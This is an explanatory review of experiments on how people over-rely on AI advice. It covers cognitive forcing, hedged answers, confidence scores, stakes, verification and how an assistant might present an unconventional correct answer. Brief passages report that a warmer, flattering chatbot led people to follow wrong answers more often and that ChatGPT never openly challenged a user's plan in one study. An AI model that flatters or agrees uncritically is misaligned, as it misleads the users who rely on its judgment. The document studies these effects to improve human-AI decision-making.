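Answering first is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave reasons, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

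Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, while others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. The researchers first analysed these three forcing designs as one group, and then found no reliable differences among them. When the AI was wrong, participants followed its choice of ingredient 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without. People who had no AI found it in 49% of the same meals, so forcing recovered only part of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

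Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy. Participants identified the right ingredient in 57% of all meals with forcing and 56% without. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but the overall averages imply that it lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% where the AI was right.

That balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the same gains and losses applied to other systems, forcing would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If it were wrong once in twenty times, forcing would lower accuracy by about 4 points. These figures are rough because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages, but they suggest that a safeguard that helps people using a weak system can make them less accurate with a stronger one.

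Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though chance could explain those differences. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. That holds for the complete swap, but when the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who don't enjoy such thinking improved by a similar amount (17 points, compared with 21).

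Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested answering first in a more demanding task, where people read a conversation and a document and then wrote a reply. People who saw the AI's reply immediately used more of it than those who wrote their own first, but writing first didn't offset the harm from the AI's false statements.

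Another way to make people think is to explain only part of an AI's suggestion and leave them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies of this approach, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. In these tasks, a partial explanation reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation worked better.

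### Saying how sure the AI is

Developers can also have the AI express uncertainty. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most people also saw an AI's answer to each question. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's unclear, but…").

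First-person hedges raised accuracy from 64% to 73%. People without the AI got 74% right, so the best wording probably only restored AI users to the accuracy they would have had without such an unreliable AI. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges). People who saw general hedges spent about 23 seconds longer on hedged answers than on unhedged ones.

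The exact wording of an answer affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers opening with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 100% for "I know it's". "Pretty sure" may therefore sound much weaker to users than a developer intends.

Some parts of a long answer can be more certain than others, so Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays of uncertainty in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They asked 192 people similar medical questions, again with an AI that was wrong half the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw doubtful words highlighted in red. A control group saw no scores.

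| What changed | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Followed the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing designs (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% → 48% | about 72% → 67% |
| "I'm not sure" on half the answers | 67% → 52% | 89% → 90% |
| "It's unclear" on half the answers | 67% → 60% | 89% → 89% |
| One score per answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 55% | 83% → 77% |
| A score per reasoning step | 52% → 52% | 83% → 82% |
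| Highlighted words | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% |

The tasks differ, so the rows show the direction of each effect more reliably than which method is best. Highlighting words made people follow the AI more overall, with no sign that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. A language model can assign a word low probability because there are several good ways to phrase something, and it can assign high probability to every word of a false claim.

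People who saw scores for each reasoning step clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and also searched the web less. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably changed accuracy or the time people took.

People also disagree about what a confidence score means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, so they wouldn't need to. In an experiment with 5,151 people, labels showing confidence or sources had small effects on how people saw an answer, and these disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

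### Higher stakes and easy checking

People might take more care if mistakes cost them money. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise their answers. The AI was wrong about half the time. Some of the 85 people in the first experiment received a fixed payment. The others could lose part of a bonus for each mistake, either $0.80 out of $2 (high stakes) or $0.10 out of $1 (low stakes).

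Compared with people on fixed pay, people with high stakes more often corrected a wrong answer after good advice, and they kept right answers about as often. People with low stakes gave up right answers more often than those on fixed pay. Both effects were tiny, about 0.02 on a scale where 1 would mean no overlap between the groups. Accuracy was 48% or 49% in every payment group, about the same as guessing.

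Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure makes people use AI advice more appropriately, but it didn't lead to better decisions in their study. People who can't tell a fake review from a real one gain little from trying harder. The benefit of high stakes was no longer significant in a second experiment, in which 76 people saw explanations. People took slightly longer over the advice when the stakes were high (69 seconds compared with 63), but the difference could be due to chance. Paying people for accuracy also helped only modestly in the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

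Web search should help more, because it gives people something to check the answer against. In *The Decision to Verify* (May 2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right half the time. There was a search button next to the chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

Both errors persisted. Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people looked something up on ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were less likely to follow its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

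Visiting more ordinary websites didn't predict better accuracy. This is partly because the researchers chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so someone who checked could easily find the same mistake again. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with a second AI. But the same person did no better on questions where they consulted other AI tools more, so their higher accuracy may come from the kind of person who does this.

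Every group could search the web, so the experiment can't show how much searching helped. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, an estimated 19% of people who had the AI's answer did their own web search on a question, compared with 93% of people without AI. Access to search is of little use if the AI's answer makes searching seem unnecessary.

Yazan and colleagues also gave half their participants a warmer chatbot, with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". The odds that people followed a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version. The estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large but just missed statistical significance. Warmth probably makes people agree more in general, although the researchers treat this as a special problem for wrong answers.

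### Delivering an answer the user won't expect

None of these experiments tested how an assistant should present a correct answer that its user is likely to find odd. One proposal is for the assistant to say that the answer is unusual, give reasons the user can check, state how sure it is, and name the conventional alternative.

If a boiler keeps losing pressure, an assistant could say that it suspects the pressure relief valve, although most people would look for a leaking radiator first. It could put the chance at about 60% and suggest tying a plastic bag over the outside end of the discharge pipe overnight. If water collects in the bag, the valve is leaking. If the bag stays dry, the owner can check the radiators.

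The evidence is strongest for the check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The plastic bag test meets that condition, unlike a page of theory about valves. Reasons that are easy to check should also help with the other error, because an owner who finds water in the bag no longer has to take the chatbot's word for it.

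Experiments on uncertainty give some support for stating a probability, provided that the number is accurate and the user understands what it refers to. For example, "There's about a 60% chance that this valve is the cause" is clearer than the label "confidence: 60%".

The case for naming the conventional answer is mostly theoretical. Ibrahim and colleagues describe systems that explain alternatives when the AI's confidence is low, and Buçinca and colleagues list ruling out an alternative among existing forcing methods, though they didn't test it. Naming the conventional answer would give users who don't have their own answer something to compare the suggestion with. It would also show that the assistant departed from the usual answer on purpose. In the source model, that should raise trust if unreliable systems seldom do the same, but the sentence would soon become meaningless if a chatbot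 added it to every reply.

Telling users that an answer is unusual is also difficult because the assistant has to know what people expect. In the AutoDiscovery study, asking a language model directly what was surprising worked badly. An assistant can look up standard practice, so it can more safely say that an answer differs from standard practice than that it will surprise a particular user.

Developers' written guidance covers parts of this. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, said in its 2025 versions that the assistant exists to help the user, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". It also said the assistant should express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does, and should not steer users towards an agenda of its own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be "diplomatically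 honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It also says Claude should be willing to disagree with experts, be accurate about its own confidence and protect people's ability to think for themselves.

These documents describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. ChatGPT, for example, never openly challenged a plan in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues. The aims can also conflict, because an assistant that argues well for an unusual answer may make users less inclined to work out their own.

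### When a warning makes people reject good advice

An assistant that warns users whenever it gives an unconventional answer could teach them that such answers are bad, and they would then miss the ideas they were least likely to find alone.

Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, when the AI was correct, people who saw general hedges got 95% of questions right if the answer had no hedge and 83% if it had one. When the AI was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 33% to 48%.

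So a general hedge lowered users' accuracy by about 12 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 15 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, a general hedge improves overall accuracy only if the answer has less than about a 57% chance of being right. For first-person hedges, which lowered accuracy less when the AI was right, the threshold is about 70%. If a system that was right nine times in ten put "It's unclear" in front of every answer, its users' accuracy would fall by about 9 points. This estimate assumes that people would react the same way to a better system. It also counts both kinds of error equally, though following bad medical advice can do far more harm than missing good advice.

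The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. An assistant that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong would do better. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, recognised the drawback of needless hedging. It ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, but a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one.

Hedges on some answers may also change how people treat the others. People who saw hedges on half of the correct answers did as well across all the correct answers as people who saw no hedges, because they followed the unhedged ones more often. Whether this helps or harms people depends on whether the unhedged answers are more reliable.

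An assistant could reduce the risk by keeping "this is unusual" separate from "I'm not sure". The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, seemed very strange to specialists but was almost certainly correct. No experiment described here tested whether users notice the difference, or followed them long enough to see whether people who get repeated warnings learn to distrust novel answers or stop noticing the warnings. The closest evidence is Warren and colleagues' finding that labels stopped mattering once people knew whether an answer was correct. This suggests that a warning does less lasting harm when users soon find out whether the answer was right, as the boiler's owner would the next morning.
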